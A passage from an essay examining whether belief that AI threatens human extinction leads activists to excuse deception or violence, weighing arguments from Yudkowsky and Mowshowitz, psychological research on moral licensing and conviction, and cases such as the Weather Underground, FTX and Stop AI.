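8 billion × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 80,000 lives,

ten times what the delay saved. These numbers are invented, and they would favour violence if an attack made a treaty more likely. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that it might, because lawbreaking can tell the public that a situation is serious, much as a hunger strike does. But a hunger striker threatens nobody else, so an official can meet him without seeming to reward an attack. Studies of protest movements give some evidence on which effect is more common.

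Yudkowsky models success on the control of nuclear weapons. The American and Soviet governments hated each other but still cooperated to slow the spread of the bomb, because neither expected to do well in a nuclear war. A reader objected that they did this only after Hiroshima and the Cuban missile crisis. If governments act only after a catastrophe, and the first AI catastrophe kills everyone, patient campaigning may fail as well. That is a serious reason to doubt that peaceful methods will work, but it doesn't make violence any more likely to produce a treaty.

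### Wrong even if it works

Mowshowitz agrees that violence would be ineffective, and adds that it "would be immoral even if it were effective". His only exception is the state's enforcement of the law. This answers the suspicion that restraint is only tactical, because a person who holds his view would refuse to use violence even if it were certain to succeed.

Strict pacifism shows most clearly why restraint doesn't imply disbelief. A strict pacifist who sees a murderer attacking someone will not kill the attacker, but nobody concludes that she thinks the victim is safe. Her critics may think her principle is wrong, but they have no reason to think she has misreported what she sees.

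Mowshowitz doesn't say much about why the violence would be wrong, because he thinks almost everyone already agrees that it would be. But answering the self-defence argument requires that explanation. An activist could reply that the violence doesn't meet the ordinary conditions for defensive force, because the danger is a forecast, the executives may sincerely think their product will be safe, thousands of people share responsibility for it, and lawful ways of stopping it remain. She can say this while still expecting extinction. But some of these reasons would weaken if the danger became obvious and every lawful route closed, so they don't by themselves support a prohibition with no exceptions.

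### Does "it would not work" concede too much?

Critics argue that if Yudkowsky says violence wouldn't work, he must think it would be fine if it did. One poster told him that ineffectiveness was the only logical reason he could have for not using "smaller forms of violence". Some sympathetic readers were uneasy too. One said that long explanations of why terrorism fails give some people the creeps when they expected to hear, loudly, that it is evil.

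Mowshowitz finds the inference absurd. In his view, people focus on whether violence works because others might not know that, whereas they already agree that it is immoral. Yudkowsky gave a further reason, writing that good people might accept a moral objection but others would not, while "it would not work" answers everyone. When someone asked whether he would therefore approve of terrorism that worked, he denied having said so and pointed to his 2008 essay on ends and means.

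People often have more than one sufficient reason to refuse something. Suppose Omar learns that Ruth is planning to attack a laboratory, and he tells her that another laboratory has copies of all the samples. He chose the reason most likely to stop her, given how she thinks. It would be odd to infer that he would help her if there were no copies. People choose arguments to suit the listener, so we can infer little about their other reasons from the one they give.

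The critics also separate practical and moral reasons too sharply. Defensive force is usually considered justified only if it has a reasonable prospect of success, and an attack that predictably protects no one injures its victim for nothing. "It would not work" is therefore a moral objection too, and it should persuade even someone who believes that the builders have lost their right not to be attacked.

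The critics are right, however, that ineffectiveness is a fragile reason for restraint when it is the only one. It depends on a believer's own estimate of whether violence would work, and according to the moral-hazard argument, she will be too optimistic. She might accept that most attacks fail but decide that hers is the exception. Ineffectiveness also offers little reassurance to potential targets. Altman would have good reason to feel safer among people who would never attack him than among people who have calculated that an attack isn't currently worthwhile. Williams's complaint about opponents of abortion who reject violence as futile applies here too. Activists therefore do better to say both that violence is wrong and that it doesn't work, though giving only one of these reasons is not an admission of anything.

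### Does a dangerous belief have to be false?

A belief that could inspire violence may still be true. Some people infer that it is false, which philosophers call an appeal to consequences. The mistake is to judge whether a claim is true by whether believing it has good effects. If an engineer warns that a dam will burst and an angry resident attacks the dam's owner, the attack is terrible, but it doesn't make the dam any less likely to burst. Yudkowsky parodied the mistake by imagining laws of physics that prevent a claim from being true if it could be used to argue for violence.

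A similar but better argument has two premises. The first is that if AI will kill everyone, private violence against its developers is permissible. The second is that such violence is not permissible. The conclusion is that AI will not kill everyone. This argument is valid, and it doesn't appeal to the effects of a belief. Andrade used the same form to argue that abortion is not murder. But whether abortion is murder is partly a moral question, so a moral conviction can count as evidence about it. Whether a machine will kill people depends on how it works and what people do with it, and a conviction about Altman's rights is not evidence about either. Anyone who is sure that the violence is wrong should therefore reject the first premise rather than accept the conclusion.

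Consequences do matter when deciding whether people should voice the belief, since speech can cause harm. After the attack, one commentator wrote that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to such behaviour and had to stop. Mowshowitz objected that the commentator made this demand without regard to whether the idea was true. If it is, silence could do far more harm than speech. Yudkowsky wrote that it would be a silly way for everyone to die if nobody dared to talk about the danger.

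That defence of free discussion should make its supporters a little uneasy, because it resembles Ruth's reasoning. The harm done by any slogan looks tiny next to extinction, so the comparison would excuse every slogan, including false and cruel ones. The defence is a good argument for warning people but a much weaker one for any particular choice of words, since a calmer warning may inform them just as well. Still, listeners can check a warning, argue with it or ignore it before anything irreversible happens, which is a safeguard that violence lacks.

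### Warnings, accusations and incitement

Ruth could write three leaflets. In one, she says that the laboratory's research has a substantial chance of starting a pandemic. In another, she calls its director a mass murderer. In the third, she urges readers to go to the director's house tonight and stop him. All three might anger the same unstable reader, but their claims and requests differ.

The warning makes a claim about cause and effect that a scientist could try to refute, and the accusation adds a claim about guilt. Murder ordinarily requires intent, so a director who sincerely believes that his work is safe may be reckless but is not a murderer. Calling him a murderer also supplies a premise of the self-defence argument, that he has lost his right not to be attacked. The third leaflet is incitement. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that a state may punish advocacy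 of lawbreaking only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. This test applies to criminal punishment, and plenty of speech that a state may not punish is still irresponsible.

Mowshowitz proposes such limits. He wants AI's critics to stop calling people "murderers" or "evil", even when they think the words are accurate, and to stop making remarks such as "what did you expect" or that the companies "brought this on themselves". He defends saying that a particular act is very likely to lead to a particular outcome, estimating the probability of catastrophe, and calling minds more powerful than humans an existential threat. He thinks someone who believes that "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" should say so, but should not call anyone trying to build it a mass murderer.

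Mowshowitz's distinction is sensible, though he applies it inconsistently. He accepts calling an advanced AI model a "weapon of mass destruction", which could suggest to some readers that its makers are legitimate targets. He says he is open to argument about particular phrases. Banning accurate blame would also do harm. If executives knowingly hide a danger, the public needs to know, and a rule against harsh words can protect those executives from criticism they deserve. Ruth could follow the spirit of Mowshowitz's limits by describing what the director did and what might result, without saying what the director deserves.

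Incitement doesn't always take the form of an instruction. Some commentators blamed activists for "stochastic terrorism", speech that makes an attack by some unknown person more likely without calling for one. A writer quoted by Mowshowitz called the term unfalsifiable, a way to blame any political opponent for an attack. Another responded with the words attributed to Henry II before his knights killed Thomas Becket, "who will rid me of this troublesome priest". The first writer replied that this was plain incitement. He had good reason, because a king who says this to armed followers can expect them to act on it, whereas someone who publishes a probability of extinction doesn't name a victim or ask for an attack.

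### Who should lower the temperature?

Altman urged people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", but he also wrote that fear and anxiety about AI were justified and that he welcomed good-faith criticism. OpenAI said in a statement carried by KRDO that robust debate was part of a healthy democracy and that violence had no place in it, whichever side the victim was on.

Mother Jones (2026) read the word "tactics" as a complaint about journalism, because *The New Yorker* had just published a critical investigation of Altman based on more than a hundred interviews. That reading is possible but goes beyond what Altman said. Platformer made a stronger objection, that AI's leaders had themselves warned of the danger. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In 2023 he signed a statement that ranked the risk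 of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Platformer added that he now recommends the democratic process while OpenAI lobbies against laws to regulate AI.

Altman's record makes it hard to treat the warning alone as incitement. If stating the danger were enough to make a speaker responsible for violence, Altman would share responsibility for the attack on his own home. His record doesn't make his appeal for calm wrong, and nobody should have to defend their consistency after such an attack. His career also counts against the argument that activists who reject violence must not believe their own claims. He voiced the fear and responded by helping to found an AI company, so people who state the same danger can draw very different conclusions about what to do.

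It is hard to establish how much alarming speech contributes to violence. The Altman case can't settle this because, as Mowshowitz notes, PauseAI's rhetoric may have influenced the suspect, or he may have joined its forum because he was already alarmed. People can also become violent about AI without ever hearing a prediction of extinction. Mowshowitz describes Instagram users who cheered the attack for reasons that had nothing to do with extinction, and Platformer reports that days earlier somebody had fired 13 rounds at the home of an Indianapolis councillor who supported a datacentre, leaving a note that read "no data centers".

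PauseAI argues that organised, peaceful movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something to do and someone to urge restraint. Without them, it says, isolated and desperate people would act alone. This is plausible, but the suspect had access to such a community for two years, and its moderators warned him. He took part in no campaigns, though, so he may have had little of the involvement that PauseAI thinks prevents violence. Mowshowitz thought it unwise for PauseAI to present itself as the peaceful path in the same statement that condemned the attack, because doing so could inflame the situation. A reader could take it as a hint that violence will follow if the movement fails.

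Yudkowsky accepts that a movement's leaders must ask their followers to behave, and that society has some reason to penalise a faction that benefits from violence, because otherwise its leaders could send out assassins and then disown them. But he thinks no movement can guarantee the conduct of everyone who agrees with it, given how common mental illness is. Ruth controls her leaflets, the warnings she gives to volunteers and whether she reports a threat to the police. She can fairly be blamed for failures in those, even if no attack follows, but a stranger may still commit violence in her cause's name even if she does them all well.

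## Does belief in a great cause lead people to excuse wrongs?

Ruth excuses a lie, then a forgery, and then begins to consider force, but she is invented, so her case is not evidence about real people. If step 3 of the moral-hazard argument is right, real believers also excuse more than their cause warrants, beginning with minor wrongs. Psychologists have tested several versions of this prediction, with very mixed results.

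### Moral licensing

Research on moral licensing began with experiments that the psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published in 2001. In one, some students judged five blatantly sexist statements, such as that most women are better off at home with the children, while others judged milder versions about "some women". All the students then said whether a sales job in the building trade suited men or women better. Men who had had the chance to reject the blatant statements favoured men for the job more strongly than the other men did (effect size d = 0.87). Among women the difference was negligible.

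The figure d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. If d is 0.87, a man picked at random from the first group would favour men more strongly than a man picked from the second about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. When a large collaboration repeated the experiment at many sites, d was only 0.14, which corresponds to about 54 per cent.

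In another of the 2001 experiments, 132 Princeton undergraduates chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. One applicant was clearly the best, and the experimenters varied whether that person was a white woman, a Black man or a white man. Students who had the chance to pick the woman later leaned further towards men in a second hiring decision, and those who had the chance to pick the Black man leaned further towards white people. In *Licensing via Credentials*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) repeated this online with 932 American adults, after reviewers had approved their plan. They found almost no effect in the decision about race, with an effect size (d) between 0.02 and 0.08. In the decision about gender, people who had had the chance to pick the woman favoured men less afterwards, with a d between 0.38 and 0.50. Psychologists call this opposite result moral consistency, because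 one good act seems to make the next more likely.

Other replications have also failed. *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* retested a finding that people give less to charity and cooperate less after writing about their own good traits. None of the three attempts, with 105, 150 and 940 participants, confirmed it. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* reports that, in an online experiment with 1,765 people, those who recalled their good deeds for the environment were no less willing to support a green energy policy.

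Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, at first looked more favourable. *A meta-analytic review of moral licensing* (Blanken, 2015) combined 91 studies of 7,397 people and found an effect of d = 0.31. But the published studies had larger effects than the unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers and journals had left disappointing results unpublished. *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?* (Kuper and Bott) corrected for this with two methods, one of which gave 0.18 and the other −0.05.

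Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Their overall estimate was 0.21 before correction and slightly below zero after it. They also sorted the results by whether anyone was watching the participants:

| | Results combined | People | Effect before correction | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
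| Nobody watching | 70 | 15,313 | 0.13 | about 0 |
| Others present | 38 | 3,138 | 0.27 | about 0 |
| Somebody directly watching | 11 | 546 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

Rotella and colleagues conclude that licensing is about reputation. Someone who has just looked good in front of others can behave slightly worse and still keep her good name. That would explain why so many online replications fail. However, the result for people being directly observed comes from only 546 participants, and the corrected effect could plausibly be anywhere from 0.00 to 0.79. When nobody is watching, the effect does not survive correction.

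This weakens versions of the moral-hazard argument that rest on licensing, such as the one in the Prospect column on the Vatican. It weakens the argument itself less, because in a typical licensing experiment the bad act does nothing for the good cause, as when someone rejects sexism and then favours a man for a job. Ruth lies because she thinks the lie will help prevent a pandemic, so she doesn't need to feel that she has earned the right to lie.

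### Moral conviction

A better test would be whether people who see an issue as a matter of right and wrong care less about how their side wins. The psychologist Linda Skitka has studied this for more than two decades. She measures moral conviction by asking people, for instance, how far their feelings about an issue reflect their "core moral beliefs or convictions". *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021), a review of this research, reports that people with stronger convictions on an issue are more likely to regard their position as an objective fact. Across 21 issues the correlation was 0.50, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

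In one of Skitka's experiments, people read about a criminal defendant who died. Half read that the state executed him after a fair trial, and half that a vigilante killed him before the trial. Participants who were sure of his guilt thought his death equally fair either way. The trial mattered only to those who were unsure. This is close to the judgement that worries critics of world-saving beliefs, but participants were judging whether the death was fair, and someone can think a murderer deserved to die and still want his killer in prison.

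Another experiment, reported in *Liars, Damned Liars, and Zealots* (Mueller and Skitka, 2017), dealt with lying for a cause. It used a monologue about federal funding for Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other reproductive care. According to UIC Today's *Study examines tolerance of political lies for shared views*, participants believed the monologue had aired on public radio, and the researchers told some of them that it was true and others that it was false. Everyone valued honesty, but people were more accepting of a lie that served a moral goal they shared. Ruth's supporters might similarly forgive her for telling the journalist that forty scientists back her.

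It is less clear how far this tolerance extends. Skitka and colleagues write that people will tolerate "nearly any means, including lying and violence", for ends they see as moral. Skitka was more cautious when commenting on the Planned Parenthood study, saying that people are uncomfortable excusing heinous crimes for a moral end but are comparatively tolerant of lying. This narrower claim fits the experiments better, since most of them involved lies, unfair procedures or other small offences. In one, people who had just read about a legal decision that offended their convictions were more likely to keep a pen that the experimenters had lent them.

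In *Does crossing a moral line justify collective means?*, Pauls, Shuman and colleagues (2022) tested how far people are willing to go in protest when a moral line is crossed. Americans who had not voted for Donald Trump read an article saying that he had ordered either a registry of all Muslims living in the United States or a registry of visitors from countries with many terrorist attacks. They then rated how willing they were to take part in different kinds of protest. In the first study, with 163 people, the Muslim registry increased willingness to join lawful protest (d = 0.55) and disruptive but non-violent protest (d = 0.31). In a second study, with about 190 people, the corresponding effects were 0.64 and 0.49.

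For violence, such as vandalism or joining a riot, the differences were 0.22 and 0.18, and neither was statistically significant. Pauls and colleagues describe violence as a boundary that their participants would not cross. That may be too reassuring, because both differences were towards more violence, and studies of this size can't reliably distinguish an effect of 0.2 from zero. The results still suggest that outrage affects willingness to march much more than willingness to riot.

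Moral conviction may also lead people to excuse violence only when others share it. Mooijman, Hoover and colleagues (2018), in *Moralization in social networks and the emergence of violence during protests*, compared tweets with arrests during the 2015 protests against police brutality in Baltimore. Decety, Cohen and Cao (2025), in *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction*, report that the analysis covered 18 million tweets, and that the number with moral language nearly doubled on days when protesters and police clashed. The number of moral tweets also predicted the number of arrests over the next few hours. This doesn't show that moral feeling caused the violence, because people may use moral language when they see trouble coming.

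Mooijman and colleagues therefore also ran experiments. According to USC Dornsife's *Social media posts may signal whether a protest will become violent*, each had more than 200 participants, who read about the 2017 clashes over Confederate monuments in Charlottesville and gave their views on violence against far-right protesters. People who saw the issue in moral terms accepted violence more readily, but this depended on how much they thought others shared their view. If that is right, Ruth is more likely to accept violence among volunteers who all agree with her than if she held the same belief among people who doubted it.

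### Moral disengagement

The psychologist Albert Bandura tried to explain how ordinary people do things they would normally condemn. In his account, people feel guilty when they break their moral standards, but they can switch the guilt off. He called this moral disengagement and described eight ways of doing it. In moral justification, people present the harm as serving a worthy purpose. In advantageous comparison, they compare it to something much worse. They can also use a mild name for what they do or blame the victims. Another way, which *Radicalization Leading to Violence* notes in applying Bandura's theory to extremists, is to treat the victims as less than human.

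Ruth uses justification when she tells herself the forged memo will save lives, and comparison when she weighs one man's reputation against a billion deaths. Bandura's account therefore describes the moral hazard quite precisely. It is harder to show that the excuses cause the wrongs, because most of the evidence is correlational and someone who already wants to use violence will also look for reasons to approve of it.

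Bélanger, Snook and colleagues (2026), in *The role of moral identity in ideological obsession and violent extremism*, link moral disengagement to obsessive passion for a cause. People with this passion feel compelled to pursue the cause and base their self-worth on it. Someone with a harmonious passion may be just as devoted but can set the cause aside for family or work. Earlier research had found that obsessive passion is associated with moral disengagement, which in turn is associated with support for political violence.

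In new surveys of 202 Democrats and 232 Republicans, obsessive passion correlated with support for violence at 0.35 among Democrats and 0.50 among Republicans. The correlations for harmonious passion were 0.03 and 0.19. Average support was very low in both groups, at 1.29 on a scale from 1 to 7, so these correlations mostly reflect differences between people who reject violence completely and people who reject it a little less firmly.

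The experiments that could show cause and effect gave weaker results. Bélanger and colleagues asked 315 environmentalists to write about a time when they could hardly control their urge to work for the cause, or a time when the cause fitted well with the rest of their lives. Support for violence averaged 1.56 in the obsessive group and 1.40 in the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. In a further experiment, 179 supporters of Black Lives Matter wrote a story in which they either harmed someone and came across as truly evil, or had lunch. Support for violence averaged 2.19 among those who wrote the evil story and 1.77 among the others. That is a real difference, but imagining oneself as evil is very different from believing that one is saving the world.

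Bélanger and colleagues also asked people how much they identified with pictures of heroes and villains. In the surveys of Democrats and Republicans, identifying with villains predicted support for violence, but identifying with heroes did not. This doesn't fit the familiar picture of a fanatic who thinks she is a hero. It suggests that the danger may depend less on how important Ruth thinks her cause is than on whether she has anything else in her life.

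Some violent people may have no guilt to suppress. *How Moral Beliefs Influence Collective Violence*, a study of lynching in Mexico, argues that some moral beliefs favour violence. A person who values her family above all else, for example, may think she has a duty to avenge it. Ruth needed an excuse for the lie because it bothered her. But if she came to see an attack on the laboratory as her duty, she would feel guilty for holding back.

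Beliefs alone are also a poor guide to who is violent. Giner-Sorolla, Leidner and Castano (2011) point out that the population around a violent extremist group often shares many of its beliefs, and that only the group's methods are exceptional. Many people could therefore hold Ruth's belief, and use the excuses Bandura describes for small wrongs, without ever hurting anyone.

### Do small wrongs make larger ones easier?

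Another claim in the moral-hazard argument is that wrongs grow. In 2015 the management researcher David Welsh and colleagues published four studies in which people had repeated chances to cheat. People cheated more when the temptation increased gradually than when a large temptation arrived suddenly. Moral disengagement helped explain the difference, and encouraging people to be vigilant about mistakes reduced it. A year later, Neil Garrett and colleagues reported that people who lied repeatedly for their own benefit told bigger lies over time, while activity fell in the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in emotion.

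These experiments show how one wrong might make the next easier, as Ruth's lie made the forgery easier for her. But the participants only lied or cheated over small sums of money. Nobody went on to violence, and the dishonesty that grew in Garrett's study was self-serving. A person who lies only for a cause might stop sooner because she gains nothing, or later because she has a better excuse.

There is also reason to wait for replications before relying on such results. In a famous earlier experiment, people cheated less on a puzzle task after a moral reminder, claiming to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than those who didn't get one. The *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)* describes 25 attempts to repeat it, with 5,786 participants. In the main analysis, people who received the reminder claimed 0.11 more puzzles than the others, practically no difference. The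 escalation experiments tested something else, so this doesn't refute them, but it shows how much a striking result about cheating can shrink when the experiment is repeated. It also makes it less likely that Ruth could protect herself with a note on her desk telling her to be honest.

### Noble cause corruption

Police officers sometimes do wrong for a cause. "Noble cause corruption" means breaking the rules to achieve what an officer sees as justice, for instance by planting evidence on someone he is sure is guilty. In 1980 the sociologist Carl Klockars called the underlying dilemma the "Dirty Harry problem", after the film detective who tortures a kidnapper to find the victim. Klockars warned that officers facing it tend to assume guilt too readily.

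The Mollen Commission, which investigated corruption in the New York police, reported in 1994 that officers had falsified arrest records and lied in court. Many of these officers thought this was necessary to get criminals off the streets, and one called it "doing God's work". Ruth's forged memo is the same kind of wrong, since she is fairly sure the accident happened and fakes the proof.

The commission's findings are better evidence than a survey would be that some people excuse serious deception for a cause, because these officers risked their careers and sent people to prison. But the commission was looking for misconduct, so we can't use its findings to estimate how often belief in a noble cause leads to it. Officers may also have wanted promotion or overtime pay and cited justice afterwards. They were abusing legal powers that Ruth doesn't have, and their colleagues often protected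 them.

### From excusing a lie to committing violence

The moral-hazard argument depends on people excusing more than their cause warrants, and hardly any of this research measures that. An experiment on lying for a good cause can't show it unless somebody knows how much lying the cause warrants. Comparing people on opposite sides of an issue partly solves this problem. If each side excuses its own lies, at least one side is excusing too much. This supports the claim that conviction can bias people, but it doesn't show that Ruth in particular is biased.

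The experiments also rarely vary how much is at stake, which can differ from how strongly a person feels. Someone can have a strong moral conviction about a local zoning rule, or feel rather detached while expecting a billion deaths. The study by Pauls and colleagues comes closest, because it compared a severe wrong with a milder one, but it concerned a registry, where far less is at stake than in a pandemic. It is therefore still largely unknown whether people who believe a billion lives are at stake excuse more than people who believe a thousand are.

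*Approval of extreme right-wing organizations and social movements* (2025) describes a national survey in which 83 per cent of Americans who did not approve of such groups said that violence is never justified to advance an important political objective they support. Only 1 per cent said that it usually or always is. But when the researchers listed 17 specific objectives, 21 per cent of the same people said that violence was usually or always justified for at least one of them. Some of this increase is expected from asking 17 questions instead of one, but the increase also suggests that some people reject violence in general and make exceptions for specific causes.

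Excusing a wrong in a survey has no consequences for the respondent, and very few people who do it will ever attack anyone. Suppose that a world-saving belief doubles a person's chance of committing violence, from one in ten thousand to two in ten thousand. An experiment with 200 participants couldn't detect the change, because it would almost certainly include nobody who would ever commit violence. Yet in a movement of a million people, the belief would produce a hundred more attackers. Experiments of this kind therefore can't show whether excusing wrongs leads to violence, and the histories of movements are a better place to look.

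There is also good evidence that conviction leads people to act peacefully. According to *Social movements and collective behavior*, a meta-analysis of 36 studies with 24,708 participants found a correlation of 0.36 between moral conviction or obligation and taking part in protests. Skitka and colleagues describe another meta-analysis, covering 39,085 cases, in which people with stronger convictions voted and campaigned more, and the link was equally strong on the left and the right. During a refugee crisis in Hungary, people with stronger moral convictions about it were more likely to volunteer at shelters and collect donations. In the first study by Pauls and colleagues, moral conviction correlated at 0.53 with willingness to protest lawfully but only 0.12 with willingness to use violence.

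Caring about being a good person also seems to make people behave slightly better. In 2016 Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies and found a correlation of about 0.22 between how much people value being moral and how morally they behave. This counts against the idea that people who think of themselves as good generally behave worse.

If people who believe they are saving the world need extra restraint, the experiments support this most strongly for deception. A campaigner who would never consider hurting anyone may still round thirty-one scientists up to forty, and her friends will probably forgive her. Ruth would be wise to have someone outside the campaign check her numbers before she talks to a journalist.

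## Do movements slide from small wrongs to violence?

A movement can become more violent even if none of its members do. Suppose Ruth's campaign has forty volunteers, five of whom would consider using force. When a newspaper exposes the forged memo, thirty of the peaceful volunteers quit. Five of the remaining ten would consider force, so their view no longer seems fringe at meetings. The moral-hazard argument describes a person who excuses more and more, but a group can also change because of who leaves and how the rest influence each other.

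### Few people with extreme beliefs turn violent

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many officials came to think of radical ideas as a conveyor belt that carries people towards terrorism. In *Understanding Political Radicalization*, the psychologists McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) proposed two pyramids instead. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through sympathizers and people who think it justifies violence, to those who feel personally obliged to commit violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through lawful activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists. People can skip levels, and someone near the top of one pyramid may be at the bottom of the other.

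In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was sometimes or often justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, of whom perhaps a few hundred ever acted. McCauley and Moskalenko conclude that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. The figure comes from research on jihadism and may not fit other causes. It also describes people who already approve of violence, so the proportion who never act is presumably higher among people who believe only that the world is in danger. Pho describes a similar gap among AI safety advocates between their sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures.

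As with the unilateralist's curse, a small risk per person can become a large risk across a group. If 100 of Ruth's supporters approved of violence and each independently had a 1 per cent chance of committing it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63 per cent. Ruth could therefore be right to trust each supporter and still have reason to worry that at least one of them will commit violence.

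Lawful activism doesn't reliably lead to violence either. In surveys of American and Ukrainian students and a representative sample of Americans, *Measuring Political Mobilization* (Moskalenko and McCauley, 2009) found that willingness to take lawful action was correlated with, but distinct from, willingness to take illegal or violent action. The results gave only mixed support to the "conveyor belt" idea that lawful activism leads to violence. Some people also become violent without first adopting radical ideas. McCauley writes in ProSocial World's *Extremist violence has its roots in morality not ideology* that many join militant groups for status, comradeship, revenge or escape from their problems.

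### How militant groups close in on themselves

In *Clandestine Political Violence*, the sociologist Donatella della Porta (2013) compared left-wing groups in Italy and Germany, right-wing groups in Italy, Basque nationalists and al-Qaeda. She found that recruits had usually taken part in violence during waves of protest before going underground. This supports the idea of a slide, at least from lesser to worse violence.

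But della Porta's explanation is mainly about conflict between groups. Violence spread when police seemed to overreact to protest, and when rival groups tried to outdo each other. Friendship and political commitment strengthened each other in small militant circles. Once a group went underground, it lost touch with sympathizers who might have restrained it, and its members cared more about protecting and avenging each other than about the original cause. In a later lecture, della Porta described going underground as the start of a spiral that turns political organizations into "military sects".

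If she is right, the moral-hazard argument may describe the beginning of the process better than the end. The thought of a billion deaths might persuade Ruth to join a secret group, but if the police then shot one of her friends, she might keep fighting mainly for him.

### The Weather Underground

The Weather Underground began as a faction of Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), a large organization of the American student left. In June 1969 the faction, then called Weatherman, took over the SDS national office. It wanted a revolution against American imperialism, and the first violence it excused was street fighting. That summer members beat staff at a Harvard research centre, and Weatherman collectives fought teenagers on beaches and outside high schools because they believed toughness would win the teenagers' respect.

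Much of the left objected to Weatherman. *Summer 1969*, part of a history of SDS, lists half a dozen analyses of its founding statement and calls many of them hostile. When Weatherman called on people to fight in Chicago that October, the activist Jeff Shero complained that it "offers the unprepared a new war at home", according to *Fall 1969 Spring 1970*, from the same history. Fred Hampton, who led the Black Panthers in Illinois, also denounced the plan.

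Police shot Hampton dead on 4 December. Mark Rudd, a Weatherman leader, said in an oral history published by Longreads that the killing "confirmed our whole strategy", because it showed that a war had already begun. The group decided that month to go underground. In March 1970 a bomb that members were making in a New York townhouse exploded and killed three of them.

The deaths changed the group's thinking. In December its leader, Bernardine Dohrn, wrote in a statement to the wider movement that the explosion had "forever destroyed our belief that armed struggle is the only real revolutionary struggle" (quoted in *Whither the Weatherman*, Encyclopedia of Anti-Revisionism On-Line). Rudd lost his place in the leadership, according to *Epilogue 1970 1972*. The group went on bombing buildings, but it took more care to avoid killing and gave warnings so that people could get out.

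The group moved from fistfights to a fatal bomb in nine months. This may have been a slide, with the early brawls accustoming members to violence, or the brawls may just have been what the group could manage at the time. Its leaders had said before the Chicago protests that they were in a war and had to fight, so they already had a justification for much worse than fistfights.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried committed fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, using billions of dollars of customers' deposits to cover the debts and spending of his trading firm, Alameda Research. Several of his closest colleagues shared his aim of earning money to give away.

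Some of the earliest objections also came from people who shared it. In 2018 about half of Alameda's staff left, several of them after complaining of reckless trading, poor records and dishonesty. Caroline Ellison, who later ran the firm, gave the most direct evidence of a slide when she testified for the prosecution in 2023. She said Bankman-Fried thought that rules against lying and stealing had no place in his utilitarian outlook, and that working with him had made her more willing to do both. She also said that when she joined, she would not have believed she would send false accounts to lenders. Her testimony closely fits steps 1 to 3 of the moral-hazard argument, though she had pleaded guilty and had an interest in stressing his influence.

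People still dispute what role the cause played. Bankman-Fried denied meaning to steal. Much of the money went on investments, political donations and property in the Bahamas, and many people commit fraud without any altruistic motive. After the collapse, he told a journalist that much of his talk about ethics had been for show. He had also told an interviewer that he would accept a slightly favourable bet with the whole world at stake, which could reflect his philosophy or just his taste for gambling.

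Internal objections changed little at FTX because the objectors left and the founder stayed in control. Change came from outside in November 2022, when a news site published details of Alameda's finances and customers rushed to withdraw their money. A judge later sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Nobody at FTX turned to violence, so the case is at most evidence of a slide from smaller deceptions to larger ones.

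### Stop AI

Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded Stop AI in 2024 after Holly Elmore of PauseAI US refused to let them break the law in non-violent protests. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. Their new group wanted a permanent worldwide ban on superintelligent AI.

Stop AI first excused obstruction. In February 2025, members chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters and sat in front of them. A jury convicted one of them, the retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, of trespassing, interfering with a business and other offences (San Francisco District Attorney, *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, 2026). She later went to jail (Democracy Now!, 2026). Before the trial, she told Gazetteer SF that she would accept the consequences (*A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, 2026).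 She hoped to plead necessity, a defence that excuses lawbreaking done to prevent a more serious harm. Ruth reasons in much the same way, but she judges her own excuse, while Kaufmyn had to put hers to a court.

The break with Kirchner came in November 2025. Matthew Hall, the group's newly elected leader, wanted a more hopeful message than "AI Will Kill Us All". *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that Kirchner stormed out of a planning meeting, then came back and asked for access to the group's money. Hall says that when he refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head and later told him that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". These are allegations by former colleagues, who also say that Kirchner apologized.

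Stop AI expelled Kirchner, denied him access to the money and told the police. When members found his home unlocked and empty on 21 November, the group also warned AI companies, though it said it knew of no specific threat. OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay indoors, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. When Kaufmyn's trial began in 2026, nobody in Stop AI had seen Kirchner since his disappearance.

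Friends told Morgan that Kirchner had been under great stress and that the thought of AI harming his sister was consuming him. Hall recalled that Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress. If they are right, despair may explain what he did better than any habit of excusing wrongs. Kaufmyn joined the same campaign of blockades and remained committed to non-violence.

### The civil rights movement

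The campaigners who fought racial segregation in the American South also had a transforming goal. The motto of Martin Luther King's organization, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, was "To save the soul of America". They broke segregation laws and, in Birmingham in 1963, defied a court order against marching. King wrote in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that a person who breaks an unjust law must do so openly and accept the penalty.

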